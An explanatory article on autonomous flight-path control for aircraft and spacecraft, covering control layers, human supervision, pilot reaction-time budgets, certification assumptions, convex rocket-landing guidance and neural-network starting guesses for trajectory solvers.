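# Keeping autonomous flight paths and spacecraft navigation safe when people cannot react in time

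## What the software controls and what oversight means

In autonomous flight-path control, onboard software chooses and changes the course of an aircraft or spacecraft without waiting for a person to approve each change. It allows airliners to land themselves in fog, satellites to avoid debris without an order from the ground, and probes to correct their aim at an asteroid before their last radio message reaches Earth. Engineers give software this authority when danger comes too fast for a crew, signals take too long to arrive, or a vehicle needs more decisions than its operators can make. People remain responsible for the result, and they exercise that responsibility largely by setting limits before the flight and using additional software to check the vehicle's behaviour while it flies.

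### Navigation, guidance and control

Engineers divide the work into navigation, guidance and control. Navigation produces the state estimate, which is the computer's current estimate of the vehicle's position, speed and orientation. Guidance chooses the trajectory, a path that sets the vehicle's position and speed for each moment. Control commands the engines or control surfaces so that the vehicle follows that path.

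These jobs are part of a larger stack of decisions, and *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one for a spacecraft. An operator states what the mission should achieve, and a mission planner, traditionally a person, turns that into tasks. A path planner converts each task into waypoints. A trajectory planner converts the waypoints into commanded positions or orientations, and a low-level controller converts those into thrust or into speeds for the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the spacecraft. Measurements such as tracking error and estimated arrival time travel back up the stack. Roughly, route planning works over minutes to hours, trajectory planning over seconds, and actuator commands over fractions of a second.

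The same layers apply to an airliner landing automatically in fog. Before departure, a dispatcher and a planning program settle the route, the fuel and an alternate airport. If air traffic control assigns a different runway, the crew enters the change in the flight management system, the computer that stores the route, and has time to read and question the result. On final approach, the trajectory follows a radio beam straight down to the runway at an angle of about three degrees. At 140 knots, or 72 metres per second, the aircraft must descend nearly four metres every second to stay on it.

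Suppose sinking air pushes the aircraft below the line. The navigation software combines the radio beam with readings from inertial sensors and a radio altimeter, and updates its estimate of the aircraft's position and motion. Guidance computes a slightly shallower descent that rejoins the line over the next few seconds. Many times a second, control adjusts the thrust and moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. About fifteen metres above the runway, guidance replaces the straight line with a curve that levels out, and the wheels touch down a few seconds later. An airline crew watches and can take over, but emergency systems can also land a small aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved one of these systems, Garmin Autoland,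 for another turboprop on 30 September 2026.

Each layer corrects itself by feedback. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, *r* is the desired value, *x* the actual value, *y* the estimate of *x* from the sensors, and *e* the error that the controller tries to shrink. The controller never receives *x*, so in practice it works with

*e* = *r* − *y*.

If an aircraft should be at 300 metres and its sensors read 292, the controller computes an error of 8 metres and raises the flight path. But if the sensors read 7 metres too high, the true height is 285, and the aircraft will settle 7 metres below its intended path while the computed error is zero. A better controller would not correct this, so the safety of an automatic manoeuvre depends as much on checking the state estimate as on checking the commands.

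Engineers call the fastest layer the inner loop and the layer above it the outer loop. A person can review a route and often watch a trajectory unfold, but cannot approve each elevator movement.

### Conventional and learned software

Most flight software is conventional, meaning that engineers write down what it must do and then write code that does it. A limit on bank angle, for example, appears in a requirements document and in an identifiable piece of code, and a test can check the code against the requirement. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation. The most common kind is the neural network, a large set of simple calculations with numerical weights that training adjusts until the outputs are good enough.

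The difference matters because aviation's approval standards assume conventional software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that no one can trace a requirement to a particular weight in a neural network. A standard measure of test quality, the share of the code that the tests exercise, also loses its meaning, because a single input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree. One test can therefore score 100% and reveal very little.

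According to Hobbs and colleagues, a trained control network typically stays fixed in flight and gives the same output for the same input. It is also small, often with two to six layers of 32 to 512 nodes, and runs quickly on a modest onboard computer. The heavy computation happens beforehand, when the network is trained on thousands to millions of simulated flights. Engineers find it hard to establish how the network will behave when real sensors, actuators or surroundings differ from the simulation.

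Some software is neither written as rules nor learned from examples. ACAS X, the intended successor to the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, uses a table that engineers compute in advance. They model an encounter between two aircraft as a set of situations, actions and probabilities, and calculate a score for every possible advisory in every situation. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation and selects the advisory with the highest score. Anyone can inspect an entry, but the table is very large. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained prototype neural networks to reproduce such tables in less space. In tests on simplified versions, Christensen and colleagues found designs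 in which the network reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and they added a compact table to correct the rest.

Both approaches have a long flight history. In May 1999 NASA's Deep Space 1 probe ran the Remote Agent, a program that received goals from the ground, planned the activities to meet them, carried out the plan and diagnosed faults. It searched models that engineers had written and was not trained. Partway through the experiment it stalled because of a timing error that ground tests had not exposed. Controllers stopped the run, worked out the cause, and completed the remaining objectives in a shorter run days later. The same probe carried an autonomous navigation system, which photographed asteroids against the background stars, calculated the probe's position from the photographs and adjusted the thrust of its ion engine. That July it steered the probe past the asteroid Braille,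 but the asteroid was fainter in the camera than the team had expected, and the software failed to keep it in view for close-up pictures.

Also in 1999, NASA and Boeing began flying neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first flights used networks with fixed weights to estimate how the aircraft responded to its controls. Later flights, from 2006 to 2008, let a network adjust the control commands while it was still learning. Pitch control improved under structural damage. Results with faulty control surfaces were mixed, and the aircraft sometimes rolled from side to side as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. One of the main aims of NASA's next programme was adaptive control that engineers could verify.

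In late 2026, conventional software still does most of the flying. In September, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told Asia-Pacific regulators that AI was "being explored" in areas such as assistance to aircrew and air traffic controllers, and it expected near-term uses to be incremental (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), reporting from a conference in Cologne, said the agency's first AI rules were still a proposal that month. One system shown there helps crews compare options in a difficult situation, but its maker said that "the pilot remains the decision-maker." *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (AirPro News, 2026) reports that Dassault has flight-tested two AI algorithms in the cockpit of its Rafale fighter, but for a version due in the 2030s.

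The civil examples that are furthest along also give advice. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the company and the FAA agreed on the evidence needed to approve it. They chose this function because a wrong recommendation would do little harm. EASA has said it will not initially accept any learned components in functions whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so.

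In orbit, learned control is at the experimental stage. The University of Würzburg has demonstrated a network that controls a satellite's orientation, and the work of Hobbs and colleagues includes a flight test of another. Researchers seem to have begun with orientation because orientation control is easier to train and safer to test than control of movement along an orbit. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or contact for a while, but one that fires its thrusters wrongly may hit something.

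Some small commercial drones, which face lighter approval rules than airliners, already use neural networks to detect and avoid obstacles. Learned software has also entered airline operations at the slowest layer, on the ground. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) notes that dispatchers increasingly rely on neural-network programs to produce flight plans, through a process they mostly cannot see into. A crew can still reject such a plan, so the opacity is less dangerous than it would be in a flight-control computer.

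### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of autonomy usually describe the human role in relation to a loop. A person *in the loop* approves or performs each action, a person *on the loop* watches and can intervene, and a person *out of the loop* takes no part while the action happens. Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, illustrates the last case with a coffee maker on a timer, which works while its owner sleeps. If the owner had to supervise it through the night, the machine would have to display what it was doing, and the owner would have to know what it should do next and when it might fail.

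Being on the loop is therefore demanding for a person, and it provides less oversight than it seems to. ASTM, a standards body, defines the term to mean that the human can provide guidance, but the automatic system has authority to act with or without human oversight. This definition, which BSI (2024), the British standards body, reproduces in a draft glossary, does not require anyone to be paying attention.

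The terms are also ambiguous unless the loop is specified. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of a pilot who is in the loop for the decision to launch an air-to-air missile but out of the loop for its guidance to the target. Similarly, the crew of the landing airliner is in the loop when it accepts a runway, on the loop during the descent, and out of the loop for each movement of the elevators.

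The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) avoids the problem by sorting tasks, instead of aircraft, into four categories. The FAA does not use the loop terms, so the matches in the last column are approximate.

| Category | What the automation does | What the pilot does | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Helps with the task | Performs the task | In the loop |
| Supervised | Performs the task | Watches and can take over | On the loop |
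| Alternative | Performs the task without supervision, though perhaps not in all conditions | Performs the task in the remaining conditions | Out of the loop while it runs |
| Autonomous | Performs the task in all conditions | Has no means of performing it | Out of the loop throughout |

The step from "alternative" to "autonomous" matters most for safety because once the pilot can no longer perform a task, the software must respond properly to every condition that can arise in operation, including ones that a pilot would once have handled by improvising. According to AIA, the US aerospace industry's trade association, the newest airliners, and not just experimental aircraft, have automatic flight-control functions that the pilot cannot switch off.

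Supervision can also fail. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 after the Boeing 747 had strayed far off its route into Soviet airspace. Barshi attributes the loss in part to a crew that probably did not notice that the autopilot had not switched from holding a heading to following the programmed route, although they were on the loop for hours and had ample time to act. EASA says that placing a human in the loop is not enough without training, alerts, and a workable means of override and recovery.

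### Oversight before, during and after flight

People can exercise control before a flight by deciding what the software may do and where. They set its operational domain, the conditions they have designed it for and shown it can handle. For an automatic landing, these include a maximum crosswind. People also test the software beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues recommend testing a spacecraft controller first in pure simulation, then on its real processor, then with real sensors and actuators, and then with robots that imitate the satellite's motion. At each stage, the controller's outputs should change the situation it faces next. Tests that only replay recorded data cannot show how a poor early command leads to a worse position later.

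During the flight, a person can override the software if there is time. Otherwise the vehicle needs its own safeguards, such as a fallback to a simpler mode, or runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks a complex controller and corrects or replaces its commands. In some operations, a person may not be able to override the software at all. In June, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to "advanced automation", including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. For those operations, people have to decide before take-off how to handle situations that a crew would otherwise have judged on the spot.

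After the flight, people can examine the record. The EASA guidance that Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise calls for data recording so that operators can monitor safe use, manufacturers can keep their safety assessments current, and investigators can reconstruct accidents. The recordings matter especially for learned components, because an investigator can read the conventional code that produced a bad command but can learn little from a network's weights. With the recorded inputs and an exact copy of the network, the investigator can at least reproduce the output and vary the inputs to see what changes it. Records from uneventful flights are also useful, since they can show that conditions have drifted away from the training data before the drift causes an accident.

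## When a human response would come too late

A person can correct a flight path only if there is time, and engineers can check whether there is by adding up the steps. Sensors must detect the danger. Someone must recognise it, decide what to do, and move the controls or send a command. If that person is far away, the data must reach them and the command must travel back. The vehicle must then complete the manoeuvre. All of this has to fit within the time budget *T*, the time between the first sign of danger and the last moment at which a manoeuvre can still prevent harm:

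*t*(sensing) + *t*(recognition) + *t*(decision) + *t*(action) + *t*(signal) + *t*(manoeuvre) ≤ *T*

The sum includes the time the manoeuvre takes because a manoeuvre prevents harm only once it has changed the path far enough. *T* therefore runs until the deadline for that change. Software must satisfy the same inequality, but it can complete recognition, decision and action in a fraction of a second.

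The time a person has to react is *T* minus the time taken by sensing, signal delay and the manoeuvre. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the FAA, call this the available reaction time. It can be much shorter than the warning time. In July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly, and struck the seawall in front of the runway. A NASA paper for a working group on certification quotes the accident investigators' conclusion that a warning would have come about 11 seconds before impact and that the crew would have needed further time to act. Under US rules, an airliner's ability to climb away from a landing is calculated using the thrust available eight seconds after the pilot moves the levers. If the engines had needed all eight seconds, the crew would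 have had about three seconds to recognise the problem, decide and act, and the aircraft would have had no time to gain speed.

### A dive towards the ground

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 100 metres per second, and that in a hard pull-up its wings can produce a net upward acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times gravity after subtracting the aircraft's weight. If *v* is the sink rate, *a* the net acceleration and *τ* the delay before the pull-up begins, the aircraft loses a height of

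*h* = *vτ* + *v*²/2*a*.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second and can slow its descent by 40 metres per second each second. If it responds without delay, it loses 100²/80 = 125 metres over 2.5 seconds. A pilot who takes 2 seconds to respond adds 200 metres, making 325. A computer that takes 0.2 seconds adds 20 metres, making 145. If the aircraft is 300 metres up when the danger becomes apparent, it hits the ground if the pilot responds but clears it by 155 metres if the computer does. The available reaction time is (300 − 125)/100 = 1.75 seconds.

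An aircraft usually loses more height than this in a real recovery. The formula assumes the aircraft reaches its full acceleration at once, but a real one may first have to roll its wings level. It also assumes a constant sink rate during the delay, but in a steepening dive the sink rate grows while the pilot hesitates.

The strength of the manoeuvre matters as much as the speed of the reaction. LeClair and colleagues note that certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, or a net acceleration of less than about 10 m/s². At that limit, the aircraft in the example would lose 500 metres in the recovery alone, so an automatic system would have to take over at 520 metres or higher. At that height, a pilot able to pull harder would still have almost four seconds before having to act. A gentle automatic system therefore has to intervene while an alert pilot could still recover the aircraft,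 and some of its interventions will be nuisance activations, made when there is no real danger.

US Air Force test crews sometimes dive at the ground on purpose, and they grade the risk by how much time the pilot has left to react. More than 8 seconds is routine, less than 4 is medium risk and less than 2.5 is high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, the crews require an automatic recovery system that they have tested well and trust. Billie Flynn, a test pilot who worked on the F-16 fighter's system, told Aviation Today in 2018 that 1.5 seconds was the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash.

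These limits are for attentive crews who know what is coming. For an unaware and disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues would accept an automatic intervention with 4 to 10 seconds left. They base this on limited flight tests and note that nobody has validated the accident probabilities behind the Air Force's grades.

### Assumed and measured response times

Regulators must assume some response time whenever they approve equipment that relies on a pilot to correct its failures. For airliner autopilots, the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) sets out how long test pilots should wait before they start to recover from a simulated failure. Similar assumptions underlie TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, which tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems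 Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) quotes the FAA's figures for how fast pilots should react to these advisories.

| Situation | Assumed delay | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot failure in climb, cruise, descent or holding | 3 seconds | Pilot recognises the failure |
| Autopilot failure in manoeuvring flight or on approach | 1 second | Pilot recognises the failure |
| Autopilot failure in the last part of a landing, for example below 80 feet | None | Pilot recognises the failure |
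| First TCAS advisory | 5 seconds | Advisory appears |
| Later TCAS advisory in the same encounter | 2.5 seconds | Advisory changes |

The three-second delay in cruise doesn't include the time a pilot takes to recognize the failure, which may be the longest step. For an abrupt autopilot failure, the FAA normally adds at least one second for recognition, bringing the total to at least four seconds. In an earlier edition of the guidance, the FAA called the delays reasonable because procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and the autopilot at all times. But a monitoring pilot can miss a slow failure. The 2014 edition acknowledges that in cruise a gradual roll may go unnoticed "for a significant period of time" unless an alert sounds.

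With TCAS, the longer a pilot takes to respond, the less separation the manoeuvre can produce. Advisories appear 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilot should accelerate at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 metres per second), which takes about three seconds from level flight. If the advisory appears 15 seconds before the closest approach, a pilot who responds after 5 seconds moves the aircraft about 64 metres up or down in the remaining time, compared with only 26 metres after a 10-second delay.

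Chandra and colleagues, who reviewed the research for the FAA, found very few studies that had timed pilots' responses. In one, from 1997, Beringer and Harris put private pilots in a simulator of a small aircraft and made the autopilot fail in several ways. When the pitch trim ran away, which steadily forces the nose up, 25 pilots took an average of 10.46 seconds to respond, and all but one took more than 3 seconds. They needed another 35 seconds on average to pull the circuit breaker, which was the only complete remedy. The result suggests that getting from failure to remedy can take ten times as long as the step that the FAA specifies. It does not directly contradict the FAA's figures, because these were not airline crews and the 10 seconds include the time to notice the failure.

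A prompt response can also be too weak. According to a 1986 Flight Safety Foundation study, which Chandra and colleagues also cite, pilots reacted to ground-proximity warnings within about five seconds, but many then raised the nose too slowly and too little to have survived.

Radar recordings give a larger sample, though they measure compliance and not reaction time. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of data from the busiest European airspace. The assessment allowed each pilot five seconds to react, plus a realistic time for the aircraft to change its climb or descent. Of 894 advisories that were still active after eight seconds, pilots had followed 55% correctly. In 31% of cases the response was too weak, in 9% there was none, in 4% it was excessive, and in 1% the aircraft moved in the wrong direction. Compliance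 was lowest among aircraft in level flight, where 2 of the 38 that received an instruction to climb or descend were following it after eight seconds.

Even after twelve seconds, pilots were following 54% of the advisories still active, and the share of excessive responses had risen to 11%. Slow reactions can therefore be only part of the explanation. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons, but a pilot who can see the other aircraft may judge the manoeuvre unnecessary. Their radar data refreshed only every four seconds, too infrequently to time a five-second reaction.

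Decisions that pilots have not rehearsed take longer still. After US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines over New York in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River, investigators asked pilots to fly the same emergency in a simulator. Several reached a runway when they turned back immediately. When the investigators imposed a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and choosing a course, the attempt to return failed.

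US authorities have begun to respond to the mismatch. In September 2019, after the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board issued recommendations to address what *'A Gap'* (Werfelman, 2019) describes as differences between certification assumptions and pilots' real experience. The U.S. Code now requires makers of new airliners to base their assumed response times on test data or other technical evidence, and on the scientific consensus about realistic reactions, but only once the FAA has issued certain regulations.

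### Distance, workload and incapacity

Reaction time is the most familiar reason for removing human approval. Engineers also cite signal delay, the number of decisions, and the possibility that the crew cannot respond. These reasons often appear together, but each makes the inequality fail in a different way and has a different remedy.

Signal delay is the clearest reason a human response can come too late, because neither training nor better displays can shorten it. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, a radio signal took 11 minutes and 22 seconds to reach Earth. The descent from the top of the atmosphere to the ground took about seven minutes. By the time controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the surface for more than four minutes.

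The parachute opened about four minutes into the descent, but a request for a controller's approval and the reply would have taken almost 23 minutes to travel. To approve it in time, the controller would have had to decide using data that left the spacecraft nearly 19 minutes before it reached the atmosphere, when nobody could know how the air would slow it. Landing when the planets are closer would not help much. The one-way delay varies between about 3 and 22 minutes as the planets move, and even at the minimum, a round trip would take six of the descent's seven minutes.

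Despite the same delay, people steered the spacecraft on the way to Mars. During the months of cruise, engineers could measure the trajectory, debate a correction and send it days ahead. Soviet operators drove rovers on the Moon from Earth in the 1970s, with a round-trip signal delay of about 2.6 seconds. Signal delay justifies autonomy for a decision when the round trip is long compared with the time available to make that decision.

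Operators of large satellite fleets may have plenty of time for each decision but too many decisions for people to handle. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 conjunction warnings a day, each predicting a close approach between two objects in orbit, and an analyst needs 30 minutes to assess one. Assessing them all would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 analysts working eight-hour shifts, even if every warning arrived a full day in advance. SpaceX's Starlink fleet, which makes very large numbers of avoidance manoeuvres, faces this kind of workload. The limit is partly economic, since an operator could hire more analysts or filter out more false alarms. People can also still review the riskiest manoeuvres and check a sample of the rest.

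An incapacitated pilot cannot respond, however much time is available. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, recognised the danger and radioed three times for the student to recover, but could not move the student's controls. The student did not respond, and the fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

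If the only pilot of a light aircraft collapses in cruise, the aircraft may have an hour of fuel left but nobody to fly it. A second pilot or a remote link could restore human control. Without either, the software must detect that the pilot is incapacitated, and a false detection would take control from someone who was flying safely.

### Limits of the argument

If a person cannot respond in the time available, they cannot approve each action, but this does not show that the software is safe. Software that responds in 0.2 seconds can respond wrongly, and near the ground a pilot has no more time to correct a bad command than to correct the original danger. Removing human approval therefore makes software errors more dangerous, and designers need separate evidence that such errors are rare.

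The argument also does not show that the software needs a learned component. The pull-up in the example requires a height, a sink rate and one line of arithmetic, which conventional software can compute in well under a millisecond. Most of the 0.2-second delay would come from the sensors and the control surfaces, and a neural network would not make those faster. A learned component may be useful for a task that conventional software cannot do at all, such as recognising an unfamiliar obstacle in a camera image, but the reason to use it is then that ability rather than the need to react quickly.

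For many decisions in flight, people have ample time to respond. An airliner cruising at 240 metres per second that detects a thunderstorm 150 kilometres ahead has more than ten minutes to avoid it. A crew could spend two minutes comparing routes and another two obtaining clearance from air traffic control, and still turn in good time. An airline may want software to change the route by itself to save fuel or reduce workload, but slow human reactions would not justify doing so. Crews also have time to deal with much else that goes wrong in an aircraft. According to a 1979 study for the US Air Force, quoted by Chandra and colleagues, it is a truism among experienced crews that there is "usually more than enough time to deal with most emergencies."

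The time available to react is also partly a design choice. In the dive example, a rule that kept the aircraft 200 metres higher would raise it from 1.75 to 3.75 seconds. An earlier warning also gives the pilot more time, but it will produce more false alarms. Designers should ask whether they could give the pilot more time before concluding that only a machine can react fast enough.

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that perfect safety is the wrong standard. People crash aircraft too, and the right comparison is the total risk with and without the automation. LeClair and colleagues adapt a measure from TCAS for this purpose, the risk ratio:

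risk ratio = (unpreventable + unresolved + induced collisions, with the system) / (collisions without the system)

Unpreventable collisions are beyond the system's capabilities. In unresolved collisions, the system tries to avoid the ground and fails. Induced collisions happen on flights that were safe until the system intervened. If a fleet would suffer 100 collisions without the system, and with it suffers 10 unpreventable, 15 unresolved and 5 induced ones, the ratio of collisions with the system to collisions without it is 0.3. The system prevents 75 collisions and causes 5, a net reduction of 70. A ratio above 1 would mean that the system causes more collisions than it prevents.

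This is a better test than asking whether the software ever fails, but it is harder to pass than it looks. A system that can cause a collision in any hour of flight can prevent one only in the rare hours when one is about to happen. Suppose one flight hour in a million would end in a collision with the ground, and the system prevents 90% of these. It then saves 0.9 aircraft per million hours, so causing one collision per million hours would cancel the whole benefit. LeClair and colleagues therefore want stricter limits on the risk of causing a collision than on failed rescues. They also argue that a system that succeeds some of the time is not good enough if an average pilot, at the same point, would have succeeded more often.

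The proposed limits are still generous. They would allow up to one erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision per 100,000 flight hours in cruise, and ten times as many near airports. In 2019 US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents of all kinds per 100,000 flight hours, so meeting the limits would not by itself show that the risk ratio is below 1. Most of these activations should not end in a crash, because the pilot can disconnect the system, but that depends on the pilot reacting in time.

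## How software chooses and revises a path

Guidance software usually chooses a path by solving an optimisation problem. Of all the trajectories that the vehicle can fly within its limits, it looks for the one that uses the least fuel, takes the least time or carries the least risk. Engineers divide the flight into *N* short steps. If *x*ₖ is the vehicle's state at step *k* (its position, speed and orientation), *u*ₖ the command at that step and *J* the cost of one step, the software looks for the commands that minimise

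*J*(*x*₁, *u*₁) + *J*(*x*₂, *u*₂) + … + *J*(*x*ₙ, *u*ₙ)

subject to these conditions:

- *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), so each state follows from the last by the equations of motion
- thrust and speed stay below their maximum values
- the distance to every hazard stays above a minimum
- the path starts at the current state estimate and ends at the goal

Designers can treat risk, such as closeness to a hazard, as a penalty that the software weighs against fuel use or as a limit that the path must not break. With only a penalty, the software will accept a closer pass if it saves enough fuel, whereas a limit rules out any path that breaks it, regardless of the saving.

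Planning a path can involve thousands of unknowns, even for a slow, simple vehicle. Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot 30 centimetres wide, flies around inside the International Space Station on jets of cabin air. In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) describe its state with 13 numbers and its commands with 6 at each time step. At 20 steps per second, a 40-second flight has 800 steps and more than 15,000 unknowns.

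### Convex problems and rocket landing

How hard a path-planning problem is to solve depends less on its size than on whether it is convex. A set of options is convex if every mixture of two permitted options is also permitted. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and a solver can find it in a predictable time. A pillar in a robot's way makes the problem non-convex because the robot may pass on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths goes through the pillar.

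Rocket landing is non-convex because a large engine cannot throttle down to zero. Suppose the minimum is 40% of full thrust. The rocket can fire at 40% tilted 30 degrees to the left or to the right, but the average of those two thrusts is about 35% straight up, which is below the minimum.

In 2007 Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a way round this. If *F* is the thrust vector, the original limit is

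*F*min ≤ ‖*F*‖ ≤ *F*max.

They added an extra variable, *σ*, and replaced the limit with two easier ones:

‖*F*‖ ≤ *σ* and *F*min ≤ *σ* ≤ *F*max.

The software calculates fuel use from *σ* instead of from the thrust itself. The new problem is convex, but it also allows plans in which the thrust is below the engine's minimum while *σ* stays above it. The software would overestimate the fuel such a plan uses. Açıkmeşe and Ploen proved that, under mild conditions, ‖*F*‖ equals *σ* throughout the plan with the lowest fuel use, so the engine can produce the planned thrust. A change of variables deals with the rocket's decreasing mass in a similar way.

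The reformulation made it practical to compute a landing path during the landing. In September 2013 a small test rocket in California calculated, while in flight, a diversion of about 800 metres and landed at the new target. Lars Blackmore of SpaceX wrote in 2016 that the company's Falcon 9 boosters use onboard convex optimisation to land. If no path reaches the pad with the fuel and time available, the solver detects this, and the guidance software needs another goal, such as the closest point the rocket can reach.

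### Replanning over a short horizon

Wind, engine errors and better measurements gradually make a planned path out of date. Guidance software therefore often plans a short way ahead, flies the first part of the plan, updates its estimate of the vehicle's state and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. If a gust pushes the vehicle sideways, the next plan starts from its new position and does not have to return to the old path.

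A short planning horizon reduces the computation, but it can lead the vehicle into a dead end. For example, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second and banked at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 865 metres. If it is flying up a valley and its software plans only 10 seconds ahead, a ridge across the valley enters the plan at 700 metres, when the aircraft no longer has room to turn round. Planning further ahead would help. Designers can also require every plan to end in a state that the vehicle can hold indefinitely, such as circling in clear air. The aircraft would then never enter a stretch of valley too narrow to circle in.

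### Airline routes

Airlines solve a slower version of the same problem on the ground, and a dispatcher decides whether to use the resulting route. Macaulay's *AI Takes Flight*, a presentation for the airline association IATA, lists the inputs as weather, winds, airspace restrictions, congestion, fuel burn and other operational constraints. The shortest route is often not the best one. At an airspeed of 240 metres per second, a 3,000-kilometre route into a headwind of 20 metres per second takes 227 minutes, while a route 100 kilometres longer through still air takes 215 minutes.

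Alaska Airlines has used an optimiser called Flyways since 2021 to forecast traffic and weather along each route and suggest changes. But Flyways "doesn't decide the route or waypoints", a manager at the airline says in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026). In its first six-month trial, Flyways found possible savings on 64% of the airline's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations, according to Alaska Business.

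The savings are harder to establish. Alaska told Rose that Flyways saves about a million gallons of fuel a year and tens of thousands of hours in the air. At roughly 1,500 flights a day, the fuel saving is less than two gallons per flight. The two figures are also hard to reconcile, unless they cover different periods or kinds of saving. A Boeing 737 burns roughly 750 gallons an hour, so even 10,000 hours would save more than seven million gallons. In Fortune (2025), the airline's chief executive put savings at 6.4 million gallons in 2024, but that was the total for all its operational efficiencies. None of these numbers comes from a comparison with similar flights planned without the software.

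The FAA has nevertheless given Air Space Intelligence, the maker of Flyways, an $875 million contract to build a system for managing routes across the country. In November, Broderick (2026) reported in *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* that the agency had taken an AI-powered air traffic system nationwide. FAA officials told Rose that the aim is to help controllers, not replace them.

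Better evidence exists for contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air and trap heat. From January to May 2025, American Airlines, Google and two partners ran a randomised trial on 2,400 flights from the United States to Europe. They added a machine-learning forecast of contrail-forming air to the airline's normal flight-planning software, and dispatchers could choose a route that avoided that air for half the flights. The Republic reports that the 112 flights that took such a route formed 62% fewer contrails than the control group. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, a 2026 paper, reports a smaller reduction of 11.6% across all 1,232 flights eligible for avoidance, whether or not they flew the new route.

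The smaller number better measures what the system achieved because it keeps the randomised comparison. Someone had chosen to reroute the 112 flights, so they were not a random sample. They made up only 9% of the eligible flights, so the main obstacle was getting the suggested routes flown. Uptake was much higher in a smaller trial with Cathay Pacific, which also sent updated forecasts to the flight deck. According to Google's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific*, more than 80 of about 100 targeted flights followed the avoidance routes.

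### Learned starting guesses

A spacecraft that has to avoid obstacles cannot always turn its problem into a convex one. Many planners instead use sequential convex programming, which solves a series of convex approximations:

1. Start with a guess at the whole trajectory, often a straight line.
2. Replace the curved equations and limits with straight-line approximations that are accurate near the guess.
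3. Solve the resulting convex problem, allowing only small departures from the guess.
4. If the approximation was accurate enough, use the solution as the next guess. Otherwise reject it, adjust the settings and try again.
5. Stop when the trajectory settles within its limits, or when the software reaches its maximum number of attempts.

A good first guess shortens this process, and a neural network can supply one. Banerjee and colleagues at Stanford tested this on the Astrobee robot in February 2025. They used a conventional solver to compute about 13,000 trajectories in simulation, then trained a network to predict the solution from the start, the goal and the shape of an obstacle. On the Space Station, the robot flew 18 trajectories around virtual obstacles, each twice, with the solver starting once from a straight-line guess and once from the network's guess. In both cases the solver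 produced the final path and enforced the limits on speed, force and clearance.

| Type of flight | Average computing time, straight-line guess | Average computing time, network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Movement without rotation | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

The network helped where the problem was non-convex and familiar. Movement without rotation is already convex, so a better guess helped little there. With unfamiliar obstacles, the network often proposed a path straight through the obstacle, and the solver had to repair it. A bad guess therefore slowed the solver, but the limits still applied. The guess may also have affected which route the solver chose. Banerjee and colleagues say that both guesses led to the same final trajectory, yet the average cost from the network's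 guess was about 12% higher with unfamiliar obstacles and about 32% lower with familiar ones. In a non-convex problem, a solver can settle on the best path on one side of an obstacle and miss a better one on the other side.

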